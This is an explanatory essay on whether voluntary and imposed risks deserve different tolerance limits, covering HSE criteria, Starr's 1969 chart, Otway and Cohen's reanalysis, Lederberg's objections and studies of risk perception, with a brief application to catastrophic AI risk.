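# Voluntary and involuntary exposure as a criterion for how much AI risk to tolerate

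## What the voluntary–involuntary distinction is used for

In safety regulation and the study of risk, a voluntary risk is one that a person chooses to take, and an involuntary risk is one that other people's activities impose on that person. Regulators, engineers and philosophers use the distinction when they argue about how much risk a society should tolerate. For example, one person might ski about twelve days a year in the United States. In the 2024–25 season, American ski areas had 50 deaths, according to The Colorado Sun, and 61.5 million visits, according to *How big was the 2024-25 ski season?* by the Utah broadcaster KSL. The risk of death was therefore about 0.8 in a million per visit, or about 10 in a million for twelve visits. Another person might never ski but live beside a chemical plant, where her chance of being killed by an accident at the plant within the year is also 10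 in a million.

Nobody advises the skier to stay at home after the twelfth day, but there is a rule for the neighbour. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, advises planning authorities against most significant housing developments near a chemical plant if a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million. This criterion is set out in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which HSE still presents as its decision-making process on a web page it updated in July 2024.

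The match between the two people is a little too neat, because it compares an American average with a British rule and the ski industry's count leaves out heart attacks on the slopes. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported a death rate of only 0.58 per million visits in the 2023–24 season, and at that rate the skier would need about seventeen days to reach the same total. HSE also has a reason to be strict that is unrelated to choice, since refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs little compared with altering a plant that already has neighbours. For members of the public already living with an imposed risk, HSE allows more than 10 in a million, though still only a tenth of what it allows for workers. The contrast therefore shows that rules treat the two people differently, but not that voluntariness is the whole reason.

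### The basic terms

A voluntary risk is one a person takes on by choosing an activity they could avoid without undue hardship. An involuntary, or imposed, risk is one a person bears because of what others do and has no practical way to avoid. Lightning fits neither definition, because nobody chooses or imposes it.

The words "bearable cost" matter most here, as an example from the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff shows. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) imagines two people who live at the edge of the same industrial site. A middle-aged employee moved there by choice, for the cheap housing and short commute. A child lives there because the plant opened next door and the parents could not afford to leave. Both face the same physical hazard, but only the employee's risk is voluntary. Fischhoff objects that limits on the risk at a plant's boundary do not distinguish between them.

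Some writers also include control in the definition. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, describe voluntary risk-taking in terms of personal control over the outcome and the possibility of avoiding exposure. People often have one without the other. An airline passenger can decline to fly but has no control over the aircraft, while a driver controls the car but may have no other way to get to work. The definition above is based on avoidability, so a holiday flight counts as voluntary and an unavoidable commute is at best a doubtful case.

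Individual risk is the yearly probability that one given person dies from a hazard. *Risk Metrics*, a glossary from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), allows that person to be a "specific or hypothetical individual". HSE usually uses a hypothetical person who stands in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it. HSE puts the yearly risk of death from all causes, averaged over the United Kingdom's population, at 1 in 97, which is about a thousand times the skier's 10 in a million.

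Societal risk is the probability of events that kill many people at once. Individual risk can hide it completely. Suppose that each of 10,000 residents of a town bears a risk of 10 in a million a year. The expected toll is one death every ten years. It might arrive in that form, as isolated accidents, or as one explosion every 100,000 years that kills the entire town, and each resident's individual risk would be identical in the two cases. HSE treats the second kind of hazard as a separate matter, because a disaster can provoke a political response and destroy trust in the institutions that were supposed to prevent it. (Some engineers use "societal risk" for the expected number of deaths a year, a measure on which the two towns come out the same.)

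Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a person, organisation or society is prepared to bear. HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable" risk. It calls a risk tolerable if society as a whole is willing to live with it for certain benefits and is confident that somebody is controlling it properly. Individuals may still object to having the risk imposed on them.

### From risk per hour to risk per year

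Accident statistics often give the risk of an activity per hour, while most safety limits apply per year, so comparing them takes a conversion. The usual hourly measure is the fatal accident rate. Haugen and Rausand, in *How to measure Risk?*, a set of lecture slides by two Norwegian safety engineers, define it as the expected number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. They give a rate of 5.0 for building and construction in the Nordic countries in 1980–1989, and they take a working year to be about 2,000 hours. The builder's yearly risk is then

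(5.0 ÷ 100,000,000) × 2,000 = 1 in 10,000,

or 100 in a million. (Strictly, one should multiply together the chances of surviving each hour, but with numbers this small the difference is negligible.)

Reversing the same arithmetic gives hourly rates for the skier and the neighbour, assuming that a day's skiing lasts five hours and that the neighbour is always at home. The second assumption is consistent with land-use planning, which Haugen and Rausand note mainly relies on the risk to an average unprotected person who never leaves the spot.

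| Person | Hours exposed per year | Deaths per 100 million hours | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 2,000 | 5.0 | 100 in a million |
| Skier | 60 | about 17 | 10 in a million |
| Plant neighbour | 8,760 | about 0.11 | 10 in a million |

Skiing is more than three times as dangerous per hour as building work, yet the builder's yearly risk is ten times the skier's. The skier's chosen risk and the neighbour's imposed risk are equal per year, but the skier's is 146 times as great per hour. A ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk therefore means very little until one knows whether it is per hour or per year.

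Both units are valid, since the hourly figure describes the activity and the yearly figure describes the total risk a person bears. The Cato Institute's *Safety at Any Price* similarly distinguishes "exposure risks" from the injury risk that accumulates over a month or a year. It also states as a principle that individuals can reach whatever level of accumulated risk they like (as they perceive it) by choosing among activities and goods. That holds for the skier, who can ski six days instead of twelve, but the plant's neighbour has only one comparable decision, whether to move house.

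Sports statistics often give the risk per outing, which can be converted to an annual risk by the same method. HSE puts the risk of a hang-gliding flight at 1 in 116,000 and assumes 50 flights a year, so the annual risk is about 1 in 2,300. That is more than forty times the level at which HSE advises against new houses beside a chemical plant. But the multiplication is cruder here than for the neighbour. *A Review of the Record* (1986), an article in the American policy magazine *Regulation*, points out that people who hang-glide more often become better at avoiding accidents, so risk does not rise in strict proportion to time in the air.

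### Four positions towards a hazard

Whether a risk is voluntary depends partly on a person's relationship to the activity that creates it. In the case of an airline, the operator is the company, which runs the flights and decides how much to spend on safety. The pilots and mechanics are workers, who accept some danger as part of a paid job. The passengers are users. Someone who lives under the flight path is a third party, meaning a person exposed to an activity's risk without running it, working in it or using it. One person can hold several of these positions. For example, Fischhoff's employee at the factory gate is a worker during the shift and a resident at night.

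These positions are only a rough guide to whether a risk is voluntary. A patient under anaesthetic is a user but may have had no serious alternative to the operation. A miner in a town with one employer is formally free to refuse the job but may have little real choice. Conversely, someone who knowingly buys a cheap house under a flight path is a third party whose risk is largely voluntary. Still, sorting people by position is much easier for rule-makers than finding out what alternatives each person had.

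The positions also don't settle who benefits. HSE says its limit for the public applies to risks imposed "in the wider interest of society", and it thinks people generally tolerate risk for benefits that include electricity generation. A family living beside a nuclear plant may well use the plant's electricity, which makes it a user of a sort. But the family would be just as exposed to an accident if it used none, and that seems to matter more for protection.

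British law makes those who create risks through work responsible for protecting both workers and the public, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tolerates more risk to workers than to the public. A participant limit is the highest risk a safety rule allows for workers, users or others who take part in an activity. The public-facility standard is the stricter limit on the risk a hazardous site, such as a nuclear plant, may impose on people outside it.

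A standard of this kind has to specify which outsider to protect, and assessors of nuclear plants do this by imagining the people in the worst position. HSE's examples include a child who is always in the nearest dwelling, a person who regularly eats the greatest plausible quantity of the local food most affected by the plant's discharges, and somebody who stands at the point of highest dose for as long as a release lasts. The operator has to design and run the plant so that even these people are adequately safe, and the neighbours do not have to show that they objected or that they get no benefit from the plant.

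### A claim of fact and a claim of ethics

People discussing voluntary risk often conflate two claims. The first, about behaviour and attitudes, is that people accept far more voluntary than involuntary risk. Its best-known version is in the engineer Chauncey Starr's 1969 paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, which put the difference at a factor of roughly a thousand. The second is that people are entitled to stricter protection from risks that others impose on them than from risks they choose. Accident records and surveys can test the first claim but not the second, which needs an argument about what people owe each other.

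Official documents contain both kinds of thinking and often don't separate them clearly. HSE reports that people who willingly do dangerous things are usually far less tolerant of risks that are imposed on them and outside their control. The US Environmental Protection Agency, in a 1988 notice that Fischhoff quotes, listed whether a risk is "voluntarily accepted or involuntarily imposed" among the considerations that may affect whether it is acceptable. HSE's statement is a finding about public attitudes, while the EPA's is about what a regulator may properly weigh, and one could accept either and reject the other.

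Even if people do accept vastly greater risks when they choose them, they may do so partly by mistake. HSE observes that people who feel in control may rate their own chances as better than average, for example because they think they are more agile or observant than others. If skiers accept their risk because each expects the accident to happen to someone else, their behaviour is a poor basis for anyone's rights.

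If the factual claim were false, and people lived with imposed risks as large as the ones they choose, that would not show that imposing those risks is fair. Haugen and Rausand's list of the circumstances in which people accept risk begins with not knowing about it. The child at the factory fence appears in the statistics as another person living with the plant, but nobody would call that consent. This is also a problem for the factual claim, because when people had no way out, the risks they lived with are weak evidence of what they were willing to accept.

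A further premise can connect the two claims. HSE holds that decisions about risk must reflect the values of society at large. If that is right, what people will tolerate is relevant to what the rules should be, but the premise needs its own defence. Even if we accept it, a strong ethical case for protecting third parties would not settle whether their limit should be ten or a thousand times stricter than the limit for participants.

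Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI systems cause deaths on a very large scale, up to human extinction. The four positions also apply to AI: the companies that develop and run the systems are the operators, their employees are the workers, their customers are the users, and everyone else is a third party. A skier can stop skiing, and the plant's neighbour can move away if she can afford it, but a catastrophe on this scale would also reach people who had given up AI or never used it. Fischhoff noticed a similar problem with airborne toxins, which can expose every person on the planet, and concluded that for technologies that put so many people at risk, it is impossible to ask everyone's opinion about everything. If a single event would kill everybody, each person's individual risk from it equals the probability of the event, so a limit written to protect one resident at a fence would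 also be a limit on the probability of the catastrophe.

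## Accident statistics: Starr's 1969 study

Starr's figure of a thousand came from an attempt to work out how much a society should spend on safety. Engineers can often work out how much safety a given sum will buy, but deciding how much to spend also requires knowing how much harm the society will accept for a given benefit. Starr set out to measure this trade-off for accidental deaths from technology in public use.

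Starr was dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and had earlier run Atomics International, which built nuclear reactors. He applied his results to nuclear power as an example, and at least one prominent reader took the paper as an argument for nuclear power.

Starr's method rests on his view that society had reached acceptable balances between the benefits and costs of technology by trial, error and later correction. If an activity kills too many people for what it offers, people give it up, regulate it or make it safer. An observer can therefore treat the death rate that remains after a few decades as roughly the one people accept. Economists call a preference inferred from what people did, rather than what they said, a revealed preference.

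Otway and Cohen quote the two assumptions Starr stated. The first is that national accident records are adequate to show consistent patterns in the deaths associated with public use of technology. The second is that the preferences and costs found in those records last long enough to support predictions. Without the second assumption, patterns in mid-century American records would give no guidance about a reactor that might still be running in the 1990s.

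The study relies even more on the assumption that people have accepted any death rate that persists. This is doubtful wherever people could not avoid the risk. Starr warned of a related problem, that the influence of authorities or dogma can disturb public acceptance of involuntary risks. For example, residents who trust officials about a local chemical plant may tolerate a risk they would have refused with better information, and the resulting deaths are still included in the statistics.

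### The chart

The thousandfold figure comes from a single chart. The vertical axis shows risk in deaths per person per hour of exposure, which is the fatal accident rate counted over one hour instead of 100 million. The horizontal axis shows the yearly benefit to each person involved, in dollars. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the quantity by ten.

Starr measured the benefit of voluntary activities by what participants spent on them, reasoning that people won't keep paying for a pastime that is worth less to them than it costs. He measured the benefit of involuntary activities by how much they contributed to each person's income.

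Starr measured the benefit of voluntary activities by what people spend on them, and the benefit of involuntary ones by their contribution to income. Spending is only a lower bound on the benefit, because a keen skier might be willing to pay twice the price of the lift ticket, whereas a contribution to income is meant to capture the whole gain. The mismatch makes voluntary activities look less beneficial than they are, and so makes people look more willing to take large risks for small rewards.

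The voluntary group consisted of hunting, skiing, smoking and general aviation (flying outside the airlines and the military, often in small private aircraft). Smoking is an odd member, since it kills by disease and not by accident. Otway and Cohen report that the involuntary group consisted of motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards.

Many people would classify these activities differently, since holiday flights and much driving are voluntary under the definition used here. Starr himself thought driving and both kinds of aviation deserved special comment.

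Natural hazards belong in neither group, and nobody gains from them. Starr assigned them no benefit, and Otway and Cohen note that he therefore placed their point arbitrarily along the benefit axis. Only its height on the chart is meaningful. That leaves three involuntary activities with an estimated benefit, two of which are forms of travel that people pay for. Only electric power looks much like the case of the family beside the chemical plant.

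### Placing electric power on the chart

Electric power is also the activity whose coordinates are easiest to reconstruct. The risk comes from Starr's count of the deaths associated in any way with conventional electric power, which was four a year for each million-kilowatt power station. The Stanford biologist Joshua Lederberg cited this count in a newspaper column in January 1970.

To turn this into a risk per person, one needs to know how many people such a station serves. American utilities at the end of the 1960s had about 1.5 kilowatts of generating capacity for each resident, so a million kilowatts corresponds to about 667,000 people. The yearly risk is then

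4 ÷ 667,000 = about 6 in a million.

People live with the power system around the clock, so the hourly risk is

6 in a million ÷ 8,760 hours = about 7 in 10 billion,

or 0.07 deaths per 100 million hours. That is a little below the 0.11 of the plant's neighbour. The number of people per station is an outside estimate, so the result is only good to an order of magnitude.

To estimate the benefit of electricity, Starr asked how much lower national income per head might be without it. According to Otway and Cohen, he relied on the correlation between energy consumption and gross national product, and on an assumption that the United States used 35 per cent of its energy to make electricity. He put the benefit at about $1,000 a year for each person, almost a quarter of American output per head.

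Electric power therefore goes on the chart at $1,000 across and about 7 in 10 billion up. The horizontal position is the shakier of the two, since no country like the United States had recently tried doing without electricity. (Otway and Cohen got about $100 by a different route, and did not claim that theirs was the right one.)

### How the factor of a thousand was read off

Starr plotted the other activities in the same way and drew two rising bands by eye, one through each group, with the voluntary band above the involuntary one. He wrote that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. Otway and Cohen likewise describe the separation between the bands as approximately three orders of magnitude.

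The voluntary–involuntary ratio is the accepted voluntary risk divided by the accepted involuntary risk at equal benefit. On the chart, it appears as the vertical gap between the two bands. If electric power sat exactly on the lower band, a voluntary activity also worth $1,000 a year would sit a thousand times higher, at about 70 deaths per 100 million hours. That is around four times the present death rate for skiing in the United States.

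The gap can also be measured sideways. Starr thought that accepted risk rose with the cube of the benefit in both groups. In symbols, with R for risk, B for benefit and k for a constant, the bands are

voluntary: R = k × B³

involuntary: R = k × B³ ÷ 1,000.

Since 1,000 is the cube of 10, people on the lower band accept the same risk as people on the upper band when they get ten times the benefit. People would accept the same hourly risk from a $100 hobby as from a $1,000 public utility. The finding can be stated as a thousand times the risk for the same benefit or as a tenth of the benefit for the same risk, though the first version is much better known.

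This makes the ratio very sensitive to how one values the activities. If voluntary activities were worth twice what participants spent on them, the upper band would move to the right by a factor of two. Its height at any given benefit would fall by a factor of eight, and the ratio would drop from 1,000 to 125. If the activities were worth ten times the spending, the ratio would fall to 1 and the gap would disappear. Even if ten times is too high, the size of the gap depends on a good deal besides people's attitudes to choice.

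The ratio is also an hourly one. Take the skier with 60 hours of exposure a year and a resident exposed for all 8,760. If the skier's hourly risk is a thousand times the resident's, her yearly risk is only

1,000 × 60 ÷ 8,760 = about 7 times as great.

A regulator who applied the chart's factor of a thousand to yearly limits would be off by more than a factor of a hundred for this pair of people, even if Starr had measured everything correctly.

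### The cube of the benefit

Starr drew the cubic relationship from the main chart and from miners' pay. Otway and Cohen explain that he compared miners' accident rates with their wages and found that the rate rose roughly as the third power of the wage. On this relationship, a miner who earns 10 per cent more bears about a third more risk, and one who earns twice as much bears eight times the risk.

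Starr judged that the voluntary and involuntary activities on the main chart followed the same rule. Otway and Cohen dispute the exponent, but even if it is right for miners, applying it to involuntary risks is a large extrapolation. A miner can at least in principle weigh the wage against the danger, whereas nobody gave a family living beside a factory the choice of accepting more risk for more money.

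Starr's rule also covers benefits that are "real or imagined". This makes sense as a description of behaviour, since people act on the benefits they expect. But it would be a strange principle for deciding which risks to permit, because a company could then get permission to endanger people by exaggerating how much its product benefits them.

### Disease as a yardstick, and the number of people exposed

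Starr also suggested that people judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. He called the death rate from disease a psychological yardstick. HSE's figure of 1 in 97 for a year's risk of death from all causes gives a rough idea of the level. Spread over 8,760 hours it comes to about 120 deaths per 100 million hours, and disease accounts for most of them. (The figure is British and from a later generation, but the order of magnitude will do.)

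Starr's evidence for the disease yardstick came from charts of risk and participation over time. In both car travel and commercial aviation, the risk fell as more people took part. Starr observed that the risk of driving had settled only slightly below the risk from disease. Because so much of the population drove, he thought this level "probably represents a true societal judgment" about how much risk the benefit justified.

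The trend may mean that a society demands more safety from an activity as more of its members are exposed to it, or that people join in once an activity has become safe enough for them. Engineers may also have improved cars while Americans got rich enough to buy them, in which case neither trend caused the other. Otway and Cohen point out that Starr never claimed to have shown cause and effect, although his charts could give that impression.

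The position of driving is also a problem for the main chart. Starr counted driving as involuntary, like electric power, but its risk, slightly below the disease level, is about a thousand times the hourly risk worked out above for electricity. If accepted risk rose with the cube of the benefit, driving would have to be worth about ten times as much as electricity, or $10,000 a year for each person, which is more than twice American output per head at the time. Even if the risk of electricity were five times the estimate, driving would have to be worth about $6,000, still more than output per head.

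The risks of two activities classed as involuntary therefore differ by a factor of about a thousand, which is as large as the difference between the voluntary and involuntary groups. Choice can't explain this if the classification is correct. If driving is mostly voluntary, the lower band loses one of its three meaningful points.

Starr also used the risk of disease as a yardstick when he discussed the Vietnam War. He assumed that the country had expected some long-range benefit from the war, and found that the risk, as seen by society as a whole, was not very different from the average risk from disease outside the military. This comparison makes the soldiers' risk look more ordinary than it was, because most deaths from disease happen to old people and the soldiers were mostly young. A risk equal to the national average from disease was a very large addition to what a man of twenty would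 normally face, and many of those men were conscripts.

### The nuclear example and the quarrel over it

To show how his results might be used, Starr compared nuclear power stations with conventional ones. Lederberg summarised the reasoning in his column, which appeared in *The Washington Post*. The four deaths a year from a conventional million-kilowatt station serve as a measure of what society accepts in exchange for electricity. Suppose that an accident at a nuclear station would spread radiation and cause ten fatal cancers among a million people. The station would then match the conventional death rate if it had such an accident every

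10 deaths ÷ 4 deaths a year = 2.5 years.

No company could operate a plant that had a destructive accident every two and a half years. The plant had to last at least 30 years to repay the investment, so by these figures its owner would need it to be twelve times as reliable as the public's supposed acceptance of risk required.

Lederberg thought that this answered the wrong question. He was worried about what the radiation would do to the population, and he complained that nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500. The comparison depends on that number. With 500 deaths per accident, a station would match the conventional death rate only if accidents came 125 years apart, so the 30 years that would satisfy its owner would be far too short. The two requirements are equal at 120 deaths per accident, and the owner's self-interest protects the public better than the social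 standard only below that number.

The calculation also counts ten deaths in one accident the same as ten deaths scattered over two and a half years, so it leaves out societal risk. And as Lederberg objected, it omits other injuries, including harm to fetuses and genetic mutations.

His remaining objection was that he could not choose how much nuclear risk to bear. With electricity, he happily paid extra for safe wiring, looked after his appliances and taught his family about the dangers, which brought his risk of fire or electrocution below the average. He had no comparable way to buy more nuclear safety, and wrote that he was "not sure where I could emigrate". He wanted the burden of risk from untried technologies to move from the public to the people who sponsored and profited from them.

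Starr replied in a letter from UCLA (1970) that Lederberg had missed the point. The example, he wrote, was meant to show that protecting a large investment may often require more safety than social acceptability does, not to set a safety target for nuclear plants. He added that people use electricity at home in the same way whether it comes from coal or uranium, so the wiring precautions Lederberg described had no bearing on a comparison between the two. But he granted that they were relevant to the distinction between voluntary and involuntary exposure, which he called a principal point of his paper.

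Starr was right about the comparison of fuels, but the concession creates a problem for his chart. If householders can reduce their risk of electrocution, then they have some control over part of the death toll from electric power. Others are exposed to smoke from a coal-fired station whatever they do about their wiring. Starr entered the total of four deaths as involuntary, although it covers everything associated with electricity and so includes both risks that people can manage and risks that they cannot.

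### What Starr claimed for his results

Starr was more cautious than many of the people who cited him. In the UCLA letter he called the analysis approximate and exploratory, and denied that he had tried to establish or advocate any criteria of social value. By his own account, he wanted only to describe the balance between benefit and risk that American society had struck in practice, and to get some insight into the values it implied. He counted only deaths because this was a first phase, and he thought a fuller study should include disabilities and other costs.

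Starr listed the results under the heading "Conclusions" in his 1969 paper, but Otway and Cohen note that he called them "interesting points", not conclusions. He repeated the three main results in papers of 1971 and 1974, in somewhat different form but without appreciable change. Those papers also discussed public awareness, the acceptability of nuclear power and the significance of natural hazards. By 1975 Otway and Cohen were complaining that other writers often cited the work without enough qualification, and that some seemed to regard its numbers as "quasi-laws" of human behaviour.

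## Accident statistics reanalysed: does the factor of a thousand hold?

Starr drew the two bands on his chart by eye. In 1975, Otway and Cohen fitted the lines by computer for a joint research project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. They used Starr's own points and methods of calculation, but reproduced neither the cube law nor the factor of a thousand.

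For voluntary activities, the best fit had accepted risk rising with benefit to the power 1.8. On that line, doubling the benefit multiplies the risk by about 3.5, compared with eight under Starr's cube law. The fit for involuntary activities excluded natural hazards, which had no assigned benefit. On the line through the remaining three points, risk rose with roughly the sixth power of benefit, so doubling the benefit multiplies the risk by about 64.

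The voluntary and involuntary lines have such different slopes that they cross on the refitted chart. The crossing undermines the factor of a thousand more than the exponents themselves do, because the voluntary–involuntary ratio has a single size only if the lines are parallel.

### How the ratio moves

The following arithmetic uses Otway and Cohen's exponents, though they did not do the calculation themselves. With R for risk, B for benefit, and a and b for constants, the two lines are

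voluntary: R = a × B^1.8

involuntary: R = b × B^6.

Dividing the first by the second gives

ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ B^4.2.

The ratio falls about 18-fold each time the benefit doubles, since 2^4.2 is about 18. Suppose, for illustration, that the ratio is 1,000 for activities worth $200 a year.

| Yearly benefit per person | Accepted voluntary risk ÷ accepted involuntary risk |
|---|---|
| $200 | 1,000 |
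| $400 | 54 |
| $800 | 3 |
| $1,600 | 0.16 |

The lines cross at a little over $1,000. Above that, people would apparently accept more risk from things imposed on them than from things they choose, which is hard to believe. But the same procedure produced the top and bottom of the table, so anyone who quotes the factor of 1,000 has to explain why they reject the 0.16.

Otway and Cohen did not trust their own curves either. They wrote that the data do not really justify computer-fitted lines, because there are so few points that moving one changes the result a great deal. They fitted the lines only as an impartial test of the cube law, and called any numerical ratio based on Starr's data speculative. So 1.8 and 6 should not replace Starr's 3 as better estimates. A line with an adjustable slope and height will fit three points fairly well almost whatever the truth is.

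### One point moved

The electricity point depends heavily on one judgement, how to value the benefit. Starr valued it at $1,000 a year for each person. Otway and Cohen got about $100 by taking the $25,000 million gross product of the American industry that supplied electricity, gas and sanitary services and crediting all of it to electricity. Their method is much closer to the way Starr valued hobbies, so it treats chosen and imposed risks more alike.

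Under the cube law, a tenfold difference in benefit corresponds to a thousandfold difference in accepted risk (10³ = 1,000). This is again arithmetic, not a finding of Otway and Cohen's. Starr's involuntary band is his voluntary band moved to the right by a factor of ten, so if electricity sits on the involuntary band at $1,000, it sits exactly on the voluntary band at $100. At $100, the gap therefore disappears for electricity, the activity on the chart that most resembles living next to somebody else's power station.

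Revaluing electricity also changes the slope. Driving was roughly a thousand times as dangerous per hour as electric power, so a sixth-power line through those two points alone would make driving worth about 3.2 times as much as electricity. If electricity is worth a tenth of what Starr thought, driving is worth 32 times as much, and the line through the two points has an exponent of 2. That is close to the voluntary line's 1.8, so revising this one disputed value would make the two lines almost parallel instead of crossing.

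A tenfold error in the benefits shifts the ratio a thousandfold only if the cube law holds, so a critic who rejects that law cannot also use it to magnify errors in the benefits. If accepted risk rose in simple proportion to benefit, the same error would change the ratio only by a factor of ten, and a gap of 1,000 would shrink to 100. The ratio would still be badly uncertain, but the error would not eliminate the gap.

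### Miners' wages

Starr's other evidence for the cube law came from miners, whose accident rates rose with roughly the third power of their hourly wage. Otway and Cohen objected that a wage is mostly payment for work, since even a perfectly safe job is paid. They estimated from wage scales for bituminous coal mining that the basic work was worth about $2.00 an hour in 1967. When they subtracted this from each wage and treated the rest as payment for danger, the accident rate rose almost linearly with that payment.

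One set of accident rates can produce both results. In a hypothetical example, one miner earns $2.50 an hour and another earns $4.00. The second miner's total wage is 1.6 times the first's, and the cube of 1.6 is about 4.1. Subtracting the $2.00 that is not danger pay leaves $0.50 for the first miner and $2.00 for the second, which is 4 times as much. If the second miner's accident rate is also about four times the first's, the rates fit both a cube law in total wages and a straight line in danger pay.

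The correction has its own weakness, because it treats all pay above the basic $2.00 as danger money. For the miner on $4.00, that is half his wage. Otway and Cohen cite manuals on wage-setting in which job hazard accounts for at most 10 per cent of pay, or 40 cents in his case. Some of the rest presumably pays for skill or experience, or reflects a strong union. Otway and Cohen also found that larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones despite having lower accident rates, the opposite of what one would expect if danger determined wages.

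They also cite a reanalysis by T. H. Connolly and A. Mazur, from the proceedings of a November 1970 health physics symposium. Connolly and Mazur kept Starr's total wages but added other mining industries and other American states. With the extra data, they saw no justification for inferring a cube law, "or any relationship", between miners' pay and their accident rates. This result is more serious than the switch from a cube law to a straight line, because it suggests the original pattern came from the particular mines in the sample.

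### The part of the price that is not money

One of the earliest readers to look closely at Starr's measure of benefit was Joshua Lederberg, the Stanford biologist who attacked the nuclear example in his newspaper column. Lederberg, in *Note on Starr's analysis*, an undated page, wrote down what he would have expected to hold for any economic activity:

value = expected return = monetary cost + adjusted value of incidental risk.

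A skier spends money on lift tickets and also accepts danger. If she keeps skiing, the sport must be worth at least the money and the danger combined. Starr measured the benefit by the money alone. Lederberg took him to be treating the money and the danger as comparable in size, and saw no evident logical basis for that as a general rule.

His equation matters most for the most dangerous activities, which Starr's method undervalues most and which make voluntary risk look so high. Imagine a hang-glider pilot who spends $1,000 a year on the sport and would pay $5 to avoid each one-in-a-million chance of death. (Both figures are made up.) At HSE's rate for hang-gliding, his yearly risk is about 430 in a million, so the danger costs him about $2,150 and the sport must be worth at least $3,150 to him. Starr's method would count only the $1,000. Correcting this moves the activity to the right by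 a factor of about three, which under the cube law cuts its distance above the involuntary band by a factor of about thirty. For someone who spends the same money on twelve days of skiing, the danger costs only $50, so the correction is trivial.

Thrill complicates this, and Lederberg listed it as an unsolved problem. For some people the danger is part of what they are paying for, so it can hardly count as a drawback. He also conceded that Starr was probably right, for some activities, to deny that the risk is a much larger burden than the expense. These are activities where the risk rises and falls without visibly affecting what people pay, or where participants insist that the risk is negligible beside the expense. In such cases, spending is a tolerable measure of benefit.

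Otway and Cohen object more broadly that physical danger may not be prominent in people's minds. People take up risky activities for prestige and other social reasons, and may think more about social risks than about dying. A young man who learns to ski because his friends do may worry mainly about looking foolish. If he dies skiing, his death is still counted as if he had weighed that risk against the price of the ticket.

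### Had people settled on these risks?

Starr's method assumes that society had come to accept the recorded death rates and would go on accepting them. Otway and Cohen discuss this assumption under the heading "Past is Prologue". They thought it might be true for short periods in some cases, but pointed out that society was changing quickly because of technological development. This is a problem for Starr's method because it is meant to guide decisions about new technology.

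Driving is supposed to be the best example of a settled judgement, because nearly everybody did it and the risk had levelled off. Otway and Cohen compared the growth of car travel with Americans' disposable income, and found that participation rose by a factor of about seven while income in constant dollars rose by about four. They suggested that more people drove because more people could afford a car, but said this was only another hypothesis. If it is right, the death rate on the roads around 1969 was partly a by-product of prosperity, and people may have disliked it but seen no good alternative to driving. Congress didn't treat the matter as closed, since it passed a federal law on vehicle safety in 1966, three years before Starr's paper appeared.

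The assumption is weaker still for imposed risks, because people can live with a hazard for decades without anyone having judged it acceptable. For example, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when operators first filled the reservoir, and that engineers typically did not calculate the probability of failure beforehand. When the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed engineers' unwarranted confidence that they had solved the problems that came up during construction. A revealed-preference study would treat the deaths downstream as a risk that Americans accepted in return for water and power, even though the builders had often not worked out the risk and so could hardly have told the people living below the dams about it.

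### Did people know the risks?

The same group of psychologists, at Decision Research, a research organisation in Oregon, tested how well people know the frequency of different causes of death. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) describes experiments in which college students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, judged how often Americans died of 41 causes. In one study, the experimenters told participants that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and asked them to estimate the number of deaths from each of the other 40 causes. In another, participants saw two causes at a time and had to say which was more frequent and by how much.

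People usually knew which causes of death were the most and least common, but they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They judged that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. They thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many. They also greatly overestimated deaths from tornadoes and botulism.

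If people make the same kind of error about Starr's activities, they underestimate large risks such as smoking and overestimate small ones such as electric power, so they perceive a narrower gap than the statistics show. An error of the same size as the one about accidents and disease would turn a true ratio of 1,000 into a perceived ratio of about 67. That figure is only an illustration, because the participants judged national totals, not the danger of an hour's skiing. Still, people who think they are accepting 67 times the risk have not shown that they would accept 1,000 times the risk.

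Smoking is the clearest case on the chart. The US Surgeon General's report on smoking and health came out in 1964, and many of the smokers in Starr's death statistics had started years or decades earlier, when they had much less reason to expect smoking to kill them. Otway and Cohen draw the general point from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had stressed the quality of the information people have when they decide. People with better or worse information might choose differently next time, even if nothing else changed.

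Even people who know the average risk tend to think it doesn't apply to them. Slovic and colleagues cite studies in which the great majority of people believed they were better drivers than average, more likely than average to live past 80, and less likely than average to be harmed by the products they used. They attribute this partly to experience. A driver who speeds and follows too closely still makes trip after trip without a crash and takes each one as further proof of his skill, while the accidents he reads about happen to other people.

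Newspapers also give their readers a poor sample of how people die. Barbara Combs and Slovic counted the deaths reported in two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States in alternate months over a year. Disease killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about disease. The number of deaths a newspaper reported from a given cause correlated at about 0.70 with people's estimates of how often it caused death. Slovic and colleagues interpret this correlation cautiously, since newspapers may also follow their readers' ideas of what is important.

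The participants in these studies mostly did not realise that they were guessing, and so left too little margin for error. When they put the odds at 100 to 1 that they had correctly picked the more frequent of two causes of death, they were right only 73 per cent of the time. In one experiment, 30 per cent of respondents gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more frequent than suicide, when in fact suicide was more frequent. In further experiments, most people were eager to bet on their odds and lost a fair amount of money, which the experimenters gave back.

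People who live with natural hazards have similar trouble. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains tended to treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible one. Starr lists natural hazards as involuntary. A family may choose to stay on a flood plain, but if it stays because it cannot imagine a bigger flood than the last one, it has not agreed to the risk of a bigger one.

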